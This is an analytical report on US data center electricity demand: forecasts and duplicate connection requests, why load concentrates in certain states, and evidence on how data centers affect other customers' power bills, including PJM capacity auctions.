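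Requests for grid connections are the least reliable guide to future demand, because a developer who wants one site may apply to several utilities and build wherever power is available first. *2025 Large Load Literature Review* (Frick and Srinivasan, 2025) summarizes a report by the consultancy London Economics that lists these duplicate requests as one reason demand forecasts are probably too high. It also cites the consultancy Grid Strategies, which found that utilities' combined forecast of about 90 gigawatts of data center load in 2030 was probably roughly 25 gigawatts too high. The review describes this as a 40% overstatement, which is correct relative to the remaining 65 gigawatts.

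Forecasts face other uncertainties besides duplicates. According to the same review, a task force of the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit for grid engineers, recommends that forecasters state five things about each large new load: whether the project will go ahead, when it will connect, how much of its requested power it will eventually use, how quickly it will reach that level, and how its demand will vary by the hour.

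A hypothetical company asks three utilities for 300 MW each, 900 MW in total, but builds only one site. The site's peak demand will eventually reach 210 MW, or 70% of the 300 MW requested for it. By 2030 the company has installed half the equipment, so the peak is 105 MW. At a load factor of 90%, the site draws about 95 MW on average and uses 0.83 TWh that year. Treating all 900 MW as constant demand would give 7.9 TWh, more than nine times as much.

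EPRI's scenarios deal with duplicates indirectly. A half-built data center is a real project in one place, so counting projects under construction at or near full value carries little risk of double counting. Duplicates are most likely in early planning, where EPRI counts at most 30% of projects. The risk is greatest at the advanced stage, where EPRI counts a quarter of projects in the Low scenario and all of them in the High scenario. In October, EPRI's *DCFlex Deliverables* (2026) warned again that requested capacity alone does not reliably indicate future load. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) also concludes that forecasts based on connection requests are too high compared with those based on hardware shipments.

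### How earlier forecasts have fared

The Berkeley laboratory's 2024 report estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023 and gave a range for the following years. The new estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the low end of that range. Smith and colleagues calculate that use grew 14% between 2023 and 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023, so the earlier estimate was slightly high. They attribute the change mainly to lower reported shipments of graphics chips, along with new assumptions about power use during inference.

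The forecast was off by a modest amount, and the outcome used to check it is itself a model's estimate, not a meter reading. The laboratory now expects 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the 325 to 580 TWh range in the earlier report, so it has not lowered its longer forecast. Market researchers have cut their forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, but they also expect each chip to be more powerful and more expensive, so electricity use would not fall in proportion to shipments.

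EPRI has raised its projections. Its *Powering Intelligence*, published in May 2024, projected that data centers would use 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity by 2030. The low end of the new range is just below the high end of that one. EPRI describes the new projections as about 60% higher than its 2024 ones, which seems to refer to a second paper, from October 2024, with a range of 5% to 11%. It attributes the increase to a surge in announced projects and construction over the 18 months before the latest study.

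Nobody can yet say whether EPRI's forecast was too low in 2024 or is too high now. Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a presentation on the laboratory's earlier work, explained that forecasters can base the next three or four years on chip orders and construction. Longer forecasts are much more speculative, particularly for local demand. The newer report gives a shorter horizon for chip orders, only six months to two years. Its main shipment data end in the third quarter of 2025, so any orders it could include would not cover most of the period to 2030.

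### Planning for the Northwest

Utilities have to decide what to build before this uncertainty is resolved. In April 2026, the consultancy Energy + Environmental Economics (E3) published a study for 22 utilities in the Pacific Northwest. According to *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say* (Samayoa, 2026), E3 expects new data centers to need about 3 gigawatts by 2030 across a region that includes Oregon, Washington, Idaho, Montana and parts of Utah and Wyoming. E3 found that the region could be 9 gigawatts short of power by then, and up to 18 gigawatts short by 2035.

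Most of the shortage in 2030 comes from causes other than data centers, including population growth, economic development and the retirement of coal plants. Without the 3 gigawatts of data center demand, a gap of about 6 gigawatts would remain. E3's Arne Olson said that a higher forecast of data center demand would make the shortage larger.

Sylvan Energy Analytics, a Portland firm, reviewed E3's initial findings and predicted a gap of 6 gigawatts, possibly as small as 1. Samayoa attributes the range to uncertainty about how many data centers companies will build and how much power they will use. If E3's figure of 3 gigawatts is about right, that uncertainty can't explain the whole 5-gigawatt range. Assumptions about efficiency, flexible demand and new supply probably matter as well.

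These gaps apply to the hours when the grid is under most strain, such as during a winter cold spell, so they can't be converted into annual electricity use. Samayoa's article compares 9 gigawatts with Oregon's average consumption, but the state's sales of 59.7 TWh in 2024 averaged only 6.8 gigawatts.

Planning for 9 gigawatts when the region needs 1 would leave customers paying for idle plants, and the opposite error would risk shortages in extreme weather. Elaine Hart, a co-founder of Sylvan, therefore favors measures that work across many possible futures. Efficiency reduces the gap however much power data centers use, and new renewable plants reduce how often gas plants run. Hart would treat new gas plants as a last resort. E3 expects the region to keep some gas generation for longer but also warns against building too much of it.

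Hart also proposes that data centers cut their demand when the grid is short of power, for example by moving computing to another region. If data centers drew 1 gigawatt less during the 100 most difficult hours of a year, they would give up 0.1 TWh, about 1% of what that gigawatt of demand would use over the full year. The region could then meet its peak with about 1 gigawatt less capacity. Hart says that under some of Sylvan's scenarios, the Northwest might need to build only a little more than it already plans.

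Google says it has tried this at The Dalles, Oregon. The practice is common in Texas, where it required state legislation. Hart doubts that enough Oregon companies would do it voluntarily and thinks the state may also need a law.

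## Why the load gathers in a few states

The largest data centers use the equivalent of about 10% or more of electricity sales in Virginia, Oregon, Iowa and Nebraska, according to the hyperscale inventory's estimates. A state's share can be high because its data centers use a great deal of electricity, or because its other customers use so little that even a moderate data center load is a large part of the total.

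### Large loads and small states

Comparing each state with an average one separates the two causes. In an average state, with a fiftieth of the national totals, hyperscale data centers would use 1.6 TWh, based on estimates by Guidi and colleagues, and electricity sales would be 77.5 TWh, based on the EIA's figures for 2023.

| State | Hyperscale use (TWh) | Electricity sales (TWh) | Use, relative to an average state | Sales, relative to an average state | Share |
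|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 21.0 | 138.0 | 12.8 times | 1.8 times | 15.2% |
| Oregon | 11.0 | 59.7 | 6.7 times | 0.8 times | 18.4% |
| Iowa | 7.0 | 54.9 | 4.3 times | 0.7 times | 12.7% |
| Nebraska | 3.5 | 35.2 | 2.1 times | 0.45 times | 9.9% |
| Ohio | 9.0 | about 150 | 5.5 times | 1.9 times | 6% |
| Texas | 4.6 | about 475 | 2.8 times | 6.1 times | 1% |

The first three shares differ slightly from Aldern's because the table uses the preprint's rounded estimates. Iowa's sales come from the EIA's *Iowa Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). (The figure of about 53 TWh calculated earlier from Aldern's percentage was a little low.)

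Virginia's high share comes entirely from its data centers' electricity use, since its large total sales lower the share. In Nebraska, low total sales matter about as much as data center load. If each state had average sales, the share would be 4.5% in Nebraska, 9% in Iowa and 14% in Oregon, so of the three, only Oregon would stay above 10%. Ohio's share would be almost 12% on the same basis, if the inventory's estimate for that state is right.

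States with low electricity sales can reach high shares with only a few data centers. Guidi and colleagues list two hyperscale sites in Wyoming that together use 1.2 TWh, or about 7% of the 16.8 TWh sold in the state in 2023. A third site of the same size would raise the share above 10%.

A single new campus can have the same effect in a somewhat larger state. *Data Center Overview* (Omelchuck, 2026), a talk to Oregon's data center advisory committee, describes a 1.2-gigawatt AI campus in Abilene, Texas. At 58% of capacity, it would use 6.1 TWh a year, more than all 22 Texas sites in the inventory but only about 1.3% of the state's consumption. In Nebraska, the same campus would account for about 15% of sales, with its own use included in the state's total.

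### What predicts where data centers are

A state's size doesn't explain why companies built data centers there. *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (Ancona, Lauber Bonomo and colleagues, *Nature Cities*, 2026) uses a list of 4,283 data centers bought from the company Data Center Map. About three in ten were still under development. The researchers counted the facilities in each metropolitan and micropolitan area of the contiguous United States, then fitted a regression model to 910 of these areas, with ten local characteristics as predictors. They did the same for 2,137 counties.

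The next table shows the main coefficients as multipliers. A value of 2 means that an area one standard deviation above the mean on a given characteristic has about twice as many data centers as an otherwise similar area at the mean.

| Characteristic | Metropolitan and micropolitan areas | Counties |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of local power plants | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| IT employment, relative to population | 2.1 | 1.4 |
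| Broadband quality | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Retired coal plants | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| State tax incentive | 1.1 | no clear link |
| Natural hazards | 0.6 | no clear link |
| Stress on the electric grid | no clear link | 0.6 |
| Water stress | no clear link | no clear link |

Power plants, IT jobs, broadband and retired coal plants predict more data centers at both scales, so those links are fairly believable. Their relative importance is less certain. Ancona and colleagues write that the county results confirm the dominant role of generating capacity, but broadband quality has a larger coefficient in those results.

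The size of the capacity effect is also doubtful. The model has no separate term for population, so generating capacity may partly stand in for city size. Capacity contributes most in Houston, New York, Phoenix, Chicago and Philadelphia. If the estimate is taken literally, Houston's capacity alone would multiply its expected number of data centers by nearly two million. In a simpler version of the model, the multiplier for capacity falls from 3.8 to 1.5.

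The study counts facilities instead of electricity, which is its main limitation for explaining state shares. A telecommunications site that draws 0.2 MW counts as much as a hyperscale campus. Nebraska's facilities average less than 9 MW of computing power in this dataset, while the eight hyperscale sites that produce its high share average 86 MW of facility capacity.

That limitation also affects the study's best-known result. According to *Inside the Urban Machine*, a summary from the researchers' university, NYU Tandon, 97.5% of US data centers are in metropolitan or micropolitan areas, and "the cloud lives downtown." But a micropolitan area can center on a town of 10,000 people, so the percentage includes places like Hermiston, in eastern Oregon. Porfiri, who led the project, argues in his account of it, *The Data Center Treasure Hunt*, that rural grids are unlikely to support such large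 loads, but eastern Oregon's campuses show that some can.

Data centers may also attract new power plants. In *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, Ma (2026) tracked counties from 2010 to 2024 and found that a 2.7-fold increase in data center floor area was associated with about 3 MW of additional new generating capacity, or 2 MW after limiting the influence of extreme values. Ma concludes that this effectively rules out abundant power as the main reason for choosing a site. That conclusion is too strong, because companies may pick places where they expect new plants, as the paper acknowledges. Three megawatts is also less than a tenth of an average hyperscale site's capacity, so plants built in response to data centers probably explain little of the pattern that Ancona and colleagues found.

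### What developers say they weigh

*Tax Revenue & Economic Development Subgroup Findings*, from Washington State's Data Center Workgroup (2025), lists the five factors that matter most to developers in Washington: clean, reliable and affordable energy; tax incentives; regulation and permitting; time to market; and the cost of owning or occupying a site. The workgroup's 33 members included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, utilities, unions and environmental groups. Industry members said that none of the other factors matter without electricity.

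The list was negotiated, and the companies had tax exemptions to defend, so the high ranking of tax incentives should be given somewhat less weight. Water for industrial use is among the general factors but not the top five, which is consistent with the statistical study, where no link with water stress was found.

Siting priorities also depend on the type of data center. Omelchuck, a retired director of an industry association, says that operators with many tenants build where those tenants want to be, usually close to users. Cloud companies look for cheap, low-carbon grid power, good fiber, tax breaks and reliable permitting. Developers of the largest AI campuses want fast permits and enormous amounts of power, or permission to generate their own.

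Tommy Pan Fang and Shane Greenstein used county data to model where new data centers open, and found at least one colocation provider in every metropolitan area of more than 700,000 people, according to EnergyCapital. InnovationMap's *Your data center is either closer than you think or much farther away* explains that cloud companies can serve customers from farther away and often choose rural regions for scale and lower costs. A few rural campuses can therefore raise data centers' share of a state's electricity sales more than dozens of city buildings do.

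### Why one campus leads to another

Cheap power helps attract data centers, but the leading states cannot be identified from average prices. In 2024 customers paid an average of 11.11 cents per kilowatt-hour in Oregon and 10.62 cents in Virginia, the 30th and 38th highest averages in the country. These averages include households, and very large customers usually pay less.

A state doesn't need surplus generation either. Virginia's power plants produced 102.7 TWh in 2024, about three-quarters of what its utilities sold, and the regional grid supplied the rest. Developers need enough power at one site, and they need it soon. Retired coal plants can help because they leave behind heavy transmission lines and grid connections. Ancona and colleagues found that only 6.5% of planned data centers are in areas with a federal coal-closure designation, though that is about double the 3.0% of operating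 ones.

Fiber connections matter because data centers exchange traffic with users and with one another, and long or congested routes slow it down. Once a company has stored its data in one place, it also has a reason to put new computing nearby, an effect engineers call data gravity. Omelchuck lists data gravity first among Oregon's strengths. A second campus can also draw on local electricians, suppliers and officials who already know the business.

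In the 148 areas where Ancona and colleagues examined clustering, data centers typically stood less than two kilometers from the center of their cluster. This is consistent with existing data centers attracting new ones, but doesn't prove it, because each company may have wanted the same substation.

Tax revenue gives some towns a reason to welcome more data centers. In Quincy, Washington, the property tax rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of assessed value in 2006, before data centers arrived, to $0.88 in 2025, according to the Data Center Workgroup. The city also paid for new public buildings and water systems. But growth can also exhaust the cheap power that attracted data centers. In surrounding Grant County, demand outgrew the supply of hydropower from the county's dams, ProPublica reports.

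### Oregon's two clusters

Oregon has two data center industries, which grew for different reasons. OPB reports that almost all of the state's hyperscale sites are in its eastern half. Amazon is in Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla, Google is in The Dalles, and Apple and Meta are in Prineville. Umatilla County has 22 data centers, most of them hyperscale.

Google opened its data center in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006. Sightline Institute attributes the Northwest's appeal to low taxes and cheap power. Eastern Oregon also had hydropower, wind and plenty of land, and its local governments wanted investment. Campuses in these areas account for most of data centers' high share of the state's electricity sales.

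The western cluster, in Hillsboro and Portland, consists mainly of data center companies that lease space to others. *Oregon Data Centers*, an S&P Global analysis (Thompson and Lenoir, 2026), traces Hillsboro's advantage to the dense electrical network that served Intel's chip factories, which began expanding there around 1980. The area also has undersea cables. Omelchuck lists eight between Oregon and Asia or the Pacific, three of which come ashore in Hillsboro, and four more to Alaska.

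Most of Oregon's next data center projects are probably in the western part of the state. An inventory by ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia lists 32 planned or unfinished facilities. Of these, 19 are wholesale sites, which lease out large blocks of space, and Oregon's data center companies are concentrated around Hillsboro and Portland. This inference is based on building types rather than a count by county. It is less reliable for electricity use than for the number of projects, because the eight planned hyperscale sites are larger on average.

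### Iowa and Nebraska

Iowa's power plants generated 70.5 TWh in 2024, 28% more than its utilities sold, and wind was the largest source. The utility MidAmerican Energy credits nearly $16 billion of wind and solar projects over two decades with keeping its rates affordable, according to Axios' *Iowa defies trend with cheaper electricity amid AI boom* (2025). The company has an interest in that explanation, but a large supply of power with no fuel cost could plausibly attract data centers.

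Wind power can't be the whole reason, though. Ancona and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a state's energy mix and the number or size of its data centers. Des Moines has 76 data centers, the tenth most of any US metropolitan area, and unusually many IT jobs for its size. Those jobs could have attracted data centers, or data centers could have created some of them.

The availability of land affects the size of the buildings. The average hyperscale site covers 42,000 square meters in Iowa and 51,000 in Nebraska, compared with 18,000 in Virginia. Data centers can therefore reach about 10% of Nebraska's electricity sales with only eight sites. The Omaha metropolitan area extends into Iowa, so a campus there raises either Nebraska's or Iowa's share, depending on which side of the border it is on.

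### How much tax relief explains

A tax exemption can matter more to a data center than a noticeable difference in power prices, because data centers buy expensive equipment and replace it often. If a company filled an average hyperscale site with $500 million of servers, a 6% sales tax would cost it $30 million, and it would pay the tax again when it replaced the servers. If electricity cost one cent more per kilowatt-hour, the site would pay about $2 million more a year, or $10 million over five years.

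The highest estimate of the exemptions' effect comes from state audits. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's research and oversight agency, examined Virginia's exemption, and Georgia audited its own. According to the Data Center Workgroup, both audits concluded that up to 90% of the data center investment would not have happened without the incentives. Assuming the same 90% applies to electricity use, Virginia's hyperscale sites would use only 2.1 TWh without the exemption, which is under 2% of the state's electricity sales.

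The 90% estimate is an upper limit, and nobody can observe how much companies would have invested in Virginia without the exemption. The estimate also covers only investment in Virginia, and much of that would presumably have gone to another state with similar power, fiber and tax relief.

The workgroup counts 37 states that offer data centers tax incentives, and most of them have far less data center load than Virginia. Incentives this common can't by themselves explain why a few states are so far ahead. This is consistent with the audits, because if every serious competitor offers an exemption, having one gives a state no advantage over the others, but withdrawing it may still lose the state projects. The governors of Georgia and Ohio vetoed bills to pause their programs.

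The statistical evidence that tax breaks attract data centers is weak. Ancona and colleagues find a small positive link in their main model, but it turns negative in the simpler version and disappears when they look only at areas that already have a data center. Most states offer some tax relief, so there are few without it to compare them with. Such a comparison could also miss large differences in how generous the programs are. Oregon, for instance, has no sales tax to waive and offers property tax breaks instead.

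Tax relief is therefore best seen as close to a requirement for a company to consider a state. Power, fiber, land and existing campuses do more to explain which of the states considered get the load. California is a partial exception, since the workgroup attributes its growth to Silicon Valley rather than to incentives.

### Signs of a slowdown in Oregon

Thompson and Lenoir calculate that Oregon's data center supply grew by 29% a year between 2020 and 2025, to about 3.6 times its starting level. They project growth of 7% a year for the next five years, or 40% in total. ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia, using a database from the same company, project that electricity use will rise 77% by 2030. Recently opened buildings that are still filling up could explain part of the difference between the two projections.

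Several of Oregon's advantages have weakened at once. Developers took the last available plots in Hillsboro's established enterprise zones in 2024, land prices rose sharply, and the wait for power has grown longer. Oregon has suspended enterprise zone tax breaks for data centers, and many large planned expansions show no sign of construction. In October 2026, Governor Tina Kotek ordered state agencies to stop issuing environmental permits for new and expanded data centers. Umatilla County has sued to restart the permitting process.

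Other states are attracting more of the announced projects. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, rank states by the capacity they would have at the end of 2030 if companies built everything they had announced by March. Texas comes first, followed by Virginia, Georgia and Ohio. Oregon, Iowa and Nebraska are not in the top ten. Companies will not build everything they announce, but new load appears to be moving toward states with much larger electricity sales, where it will raise data centers' share less.

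Oregon's suspension of tax breaks will be a poor test of how much they matter, because the permit freeze and the shortages of land and power affect the same projects. If construction falls in 2027, the tax change could explain a large part of the decline or almost none of it.

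## Studies of the effect on electricity bills

Researchers have found evidence that data centers can either raise or lower other customers' bills. From 2019 to 2025, average inflation-adjusted electricity prices generally fell in the states where demand grew fastest. But in the regional power market that includes Virginia, the price of reserving power plants for peak demand rose from about $29 to $325 per megawatt-day over five auctions, partly because of data centers not yet built.

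### How new demand changes what others pay

A regulated utility sets rates to recover its yearly costs. Some costs, such as power lines, are largely fixed, while others, such as fuel, rise with each megawatt-hour sold. Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year, with fixed costs of $600 million a year and running costs of $40 per megawatt-hour. Its costs total $1 billion a year, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. New data centers then buy another 2 TWh a year.

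| | Fixed costs | Running costs | Sales | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centers | $600 million | $400 million | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| After, if the grid has room for them | $600 million | $480 million | 12 TWh | 9.0 cents |
| After, if they need new plants and lines | $800 million | $480 million | 12 TWh | 10.7 cents |

If the utility has spare capacity, it spreads the same fixed costs over more sales, and the average price falls. If it has to build, the average price falls only when the new plants and lines cost less than $120 million a year, and rises when they cost more.

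Household bills also depend on how the utility divides its costs among rate classes, which are groups of customers charged on the same terms. In the last row, new plants and lines cost $200 million a year. If the data centers pay all of that plus their own running costs, their price is 14 cents and the price for existing customers stays at 10 cents. If the utility charges everyone the average price, existing customers pay $67 million a year more than before. Economists call this cost shifting, meaning that one group pays for costs that another group caused.

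When power plants are scarce, data centers can raise other customers' costs even if they pay full price for everything they use. Suppose a region reserves 100,000 MW of power plant capacity at $100 per megawatt-day. Data centers then add 5,000 MW of demand, and the price rises to $150 for everyone. The data centers pay about $270 million a year for their capacity, but other customers pay an extra $1.8 billion a year, which goes to the owners of power plants. A study that checks only whether data centers cover their own costs would miss this increase.

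### Comparisons across states

In May 2026, the consultancy E3 published *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a review based on 11 quantitative studies and interviews with four experts. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for it and reviewed it before publication, though E3 says the conclusions are its own. The review found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past, and no clear relationship across states between growth in demand and rising rates.

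In one of the 11 studies, the consultancy Bates White compared each state's change in load with its change in price between 2019 and 2024. Texas and Virginia had some of the largest increases in load and some of the smallest increases in price. California and New York had the largest price increases, although their load fell. Beer and colleagues point out that the comparison does not account for anything else that affects rates.

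Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy The Brattle Group have made a fuller comparison. The latest edition covers 2019 to 2025, when average US prices rose 29% before adjusting for inflation. Changes in states' electricity sales ranged from a 7% fall to a 41% rise. According to Beer and colleagues, the laboratory found that average prices generally fell in the states where load grew most and rose in states where it shrank. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a slide presentation of this work, reports that a large data center load does not appear to change the pattern.

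An earlier version of the analysis, covering 2019 to 2024, used regression to separate the effect of load growth on prices from other influences. The American Public Power Association reports that the link between load growth and lower prices was among the most stable results. The laboratory also linked higher prices to spending on transmission and distribution, dependence on natural gas, state renewable energy requirements and credits for rooftop solar.

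### Can these comparisons show cause?

The state comparisons are good evidence that rapid growth in demand doesn't always raise prices. They are weaker evidence that growth lowers prices, because at least three other factors could produce the same pattern.

Electricity prices can affect demand. Companies that use a lot of power look for places where it is cheap and likely to stay cheap. Where prices climb steeply, customers cut back or put solar panels on their roofs. States with falling prices would then tend to have growing demand even if that growth had no effect on prices.

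Other costs can also outweigh the effect of demand. California's prices rose largely because of wildfire spending and rooftop solar credits. Yet Pacific Gas & Electric, a large utility there, says that growth in large loads helped it cut rates four times in two years, and estimates that each additional gigawatt could lower bills by 1%. This is the company's own account, but if it is right, new load helped lower prices in a state that appears in the comparison as an example of high prices and shrinking demand.

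The third problem is that very large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour, so their arrival lowers a state's average price even if nobody's rate changes. Suppose utilities sell 4 TWh to households at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and 6 TWh to businesses at 8 cents, for an average of 9.6 cents. If data centers then buy another 4 TWh at 6 cents, the average drops to 8.6 cents, although households still pay 12 cents.

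These explanations are hard to separate. In North Dakota, for example, the average price fell by nearly one cent per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026), a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, cites the view that demand from data centers was at least partly responsible. But as the example above shows, a change in the mix of customers could by itself produce a fall of that size.

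The mix can't be the full explanation, because the laboratory found that household prices fell in North Dakota too, as they did in New Mexico and Nebraska, while business load grew substantially in all three states. It still isn't clear that data centers were the cause. EPRI's estimates of their share of North Dakota's electricity have changed so much that it is hard to tell how much of the new load they account for, and oil and gas production also uses a lot of power there. The example supports little more than the claim that a state can add large customers without raising household prices.

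### What happened in counties after a data center opened

A March 2026 working paper by Yue and Zeng of the Georgia Institute of Technology comes closer to testing whether data centers cause electricity prices to change. Using data from 2010 to 2024, they measured how prices differed between three years before and three years after a US county's first data center opened, then compared that change with the change in counties without a data center. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of national trends and of any fixed differences between counties.

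Utilities spread their costs over whole service areas, which often include many counties. If a data center raises prices everywhere its utility operates, a comparison between two of that utility's counties will show no difference. Yue and Zeng therefore looked separately at counties that share a utility with few neighbors. Beer and colleagues report that prices in those counties rose by about 5.0% overall, 6.6% for industrial customers, and 3.6% each for households and commercial customers. A 3.6% increase adds $5.40 to a household bill of $150 a month. Elsewhere the estimates were weaker or not statistically significant, which Yue and Zeng attribute to the difficulty of measuring price effects when many counties share a utility.

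Beer and colleagues raise fair objections. Companies may choose counties that were already growing faster, the utilities in this group are probably small, and the median data center was only 10 MW, a quarter of the average hyperscale site in the Harvard-led inventory. A small utility may need a new substation for a load that a large one could serve without one. Even so, following the same places over time is a better test of cause than comparing state averages. The result deserves more weight than E3 gives it in its summary, particularly for small utilities with their first large customer.

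The county study and the finding of "no subsidy" are consistent, because prices can rise when a utility builds expensive equipment, even if it assigns every cost to the right customers. Beer and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, but readers could easily take their headline conclusion to mean that data centers have not raised anyone's bill.

### Capacity costs in the PJM market

The strongest evidence that data centers raise costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale power market in Washington, DC, and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Of the four states where hyperscale data centers reach about 10% of electricity sales, only Virginia is in PJM.

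PJM holds auctions, normally three years in advance, in which power plants offer to be available at times of peak demand. It forecasts the peak, adds a safety margin and buys enough capacity to cover both. Every plant it selects earns the same price for a delivery year that begins on 1 June. Utilities and other suppliers pay for this capacity and usually pass the cost on to customers.

The next table combines prices from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) with data center demand figures from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor.

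| Delivery year | Auction price ($ per MW-day) | Data center load in the forecast (MW) | Of which above existing load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | not analyzed | not analyzed |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 7,927 | 4,654 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 11,993 | 7,892 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 17,071 | 13,018 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 21,470 | 16,436 |

To estimate data centers' effect, the monitor removes their load from the forecast and calculates what the auction would have cost with the same power plants on offer. In the latest auction, held in July 2026, charges totaled $16.4 billion. The monitor estimates that they would have been $10.1 billion without data centers, and attributes the remaining $6.3 billion, or 38.2%, to them. Over four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46.2% of all charges.

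Data centers' share of the charges has fallen even though their forecast load has nearly tripled. Subtracting the two latest auctions from the four-auction total leaves $16.6 billion attributed to data centers in the first two, or about 54% of the charges in those auctions. The share fell partly because of a price cap that PJM agreed with state governors and federal regulators. Techstrong IT reports that, by PJM's calculation, the July auction would have cleared at $554.72 without the cap. At that price, the same capacity would have cost about $28 billion, and the monitor's method would have attributed nearly $18 billion to data centers. The share also fell because costs unrelated to data centers rose. By the monitor's figures, charges without data centers would have averaged about $7 billion in the first two auctions, compared with $10 billion in each of the last two.

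### From auction charges to bills

PJM (2026) cautions that the $16.4 billion in auction charges is not the total cost to customers, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price. When that price rises, a utility that owns plants pays more for capacity but also earns more by selling it. The charges for 2028/29 won't begin until June 2028.

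The monitor's estimate for the first half of 2026 is a better guide to current bills. Wholesale power cost an average of $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Without data centers' effect on capacity charges, it would have cost $103.40. The difference of $11.11 is a 10.7% increase over $103.40. The monitor calls it a 9.7% increase, but 9.7% is the difference as a share of the final cost. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reported a similar share for the first seven months of the year.

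The difference is about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more each month if its supplier passed on the full amount. Many households will have had a smaller increase, because their utility owns power plants or bought power in advance.

The $11.11 that data centers added to capacity charges is also less than a third of the $38 rise in wholesale costs over that year. The cost of energy rose by more than $23, and in January 2026 it averaged $155 per megawatt-hour, far above any other month that year. The monitor's $11.11 figure leaves out anything data centers added to energy prices or to the cost of transmission lines. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told the trade publication Utility Dive that customers are paying for those effects as well.

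### Objections to the monitor's estimate

E3 calculated that growth in demand, mostly from data centers, caused about half of the price increase from $28.92 to $269.92 between the first two auctions in the table. It estimated that a 3.2-gigawatt increase in peak load added $121, and that plant closures and changes to PJM's rules added $171. The rule changes included a larger safety margin and lower ratings for gas plants, several of which had failed in a severe winter storm. Two other changes, including Dominion's return to the auction, reduced the price by $50.

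The two findings are compatible because E3 examined why the price changed from one year to the next, while the monitor estimated what it would have been without any data centers, old or new. E3 and the monitor also treated overlapping causes differently. Suppose a price jumps only if demand grows and plants close in the same year. An analyst who removes the demand growth will attribute the whole jump to demand, and one who keeps the plants open will attribute it all to closures. E3 removed the causes in every possible order and averaged the results. The monitor removed only data centers, so its $29.4 billion is a fair estimate of how much lower charges would have been without them, but some of that amount could also be attributed to other causes.

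Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put most of the blame on PJM in *Full of Cold Air*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells energy data, and spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both this estimate and the monitor's could be correct. If PJM bought too much capacity in a market that was already tight, either fixing the model or reducing demand would have lowered the price.

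PJM responded that the prices accurately reflect supply and demand, according to Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid*. This response defends the auction but does not dispute that data centers raised demand.

A weakness of the monitor's method is that it assumes the same supply of power plants with and without data centers. Without data centers, prices would have stayed low for longer, and more owners might have closed old plants. The auction without data centers would then have been more expensive than the monitor calculates, and the effect of data centers smaller. The monitor acknowledges that supply would eventually have become tight anyway but argues, in a passage quoted by RTO Insider, that this would have happened slowly enough for the market to respond.

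The largest uncertainty is whether the expected data centers will open. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the 2027/28 auction, about $6.2 billion came from sites that did not yet exist, Utility Dive reported in January. Some of these sites may never open, because some requests for power are duplicates. PJM buys capacity to match its forecast, so if the data centers don't open, other customers will have paid for capacity that the region didn't need.

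The monitor wants PJM to take data centers out of the main auction and have them contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* on 19 November that state ratepayer advocates had joined the monitor in asking PJM to postpone its December auction. They said holding it as planned could unnecessarily cost consumers billions of dollars.

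### Evidence from Virginia, Oregon, Iowa and Nebraska

The most thorough state study covers Virginia. In 2024, E3 examined utility rates there for JLARC, the legislature's oversight agency, and found that data centers were paying their proportional share of generation, transmission and distribution costs, with no significant cost shift to households or small businesses.

That is good evidence about how Virginia had divided its costs up to then. It doesn't show that data centers had no effect on total costs, and E3 finished the work before the $269.92 capacity price took effect in June 2025. E3 also warned that a fast-growing class can pay too little until regulators next update each class's share of costs, which they do only from time to time. It thought data centers were unlikely to bring rates down in the near term if utilities did not invest ahead of demand.

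Such a study could miss costs shifted to other customers, most plausibly through transmission. When a very large data center connects directly to high-voltage lines, all customers in the region can end up sharing the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 such projects in seven PJM states in 2024, with an estimated cost of $4.36 billion. Utilities described only six as having no cost to other customers. Beer and colleagues consider the concern valid but note that data centers may have covered some of these costs under contracts that the filings don't show. The $4.36 billion is therefore closer to an upper limit on the costs shifted to other customers than to an estimate of them.

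Private contracts make such costs harder to trace. According to Latham & Watkins, Harvard Law School researchers reviewed proceedings in 40 states on special contracts between utilities and large customers, and found that regulators often approved the contracts without much analysis. E3 replies, correctly, that confidential contracts usually still go before regulators, but this doesn't show outsiders how closely the regulators examined them.

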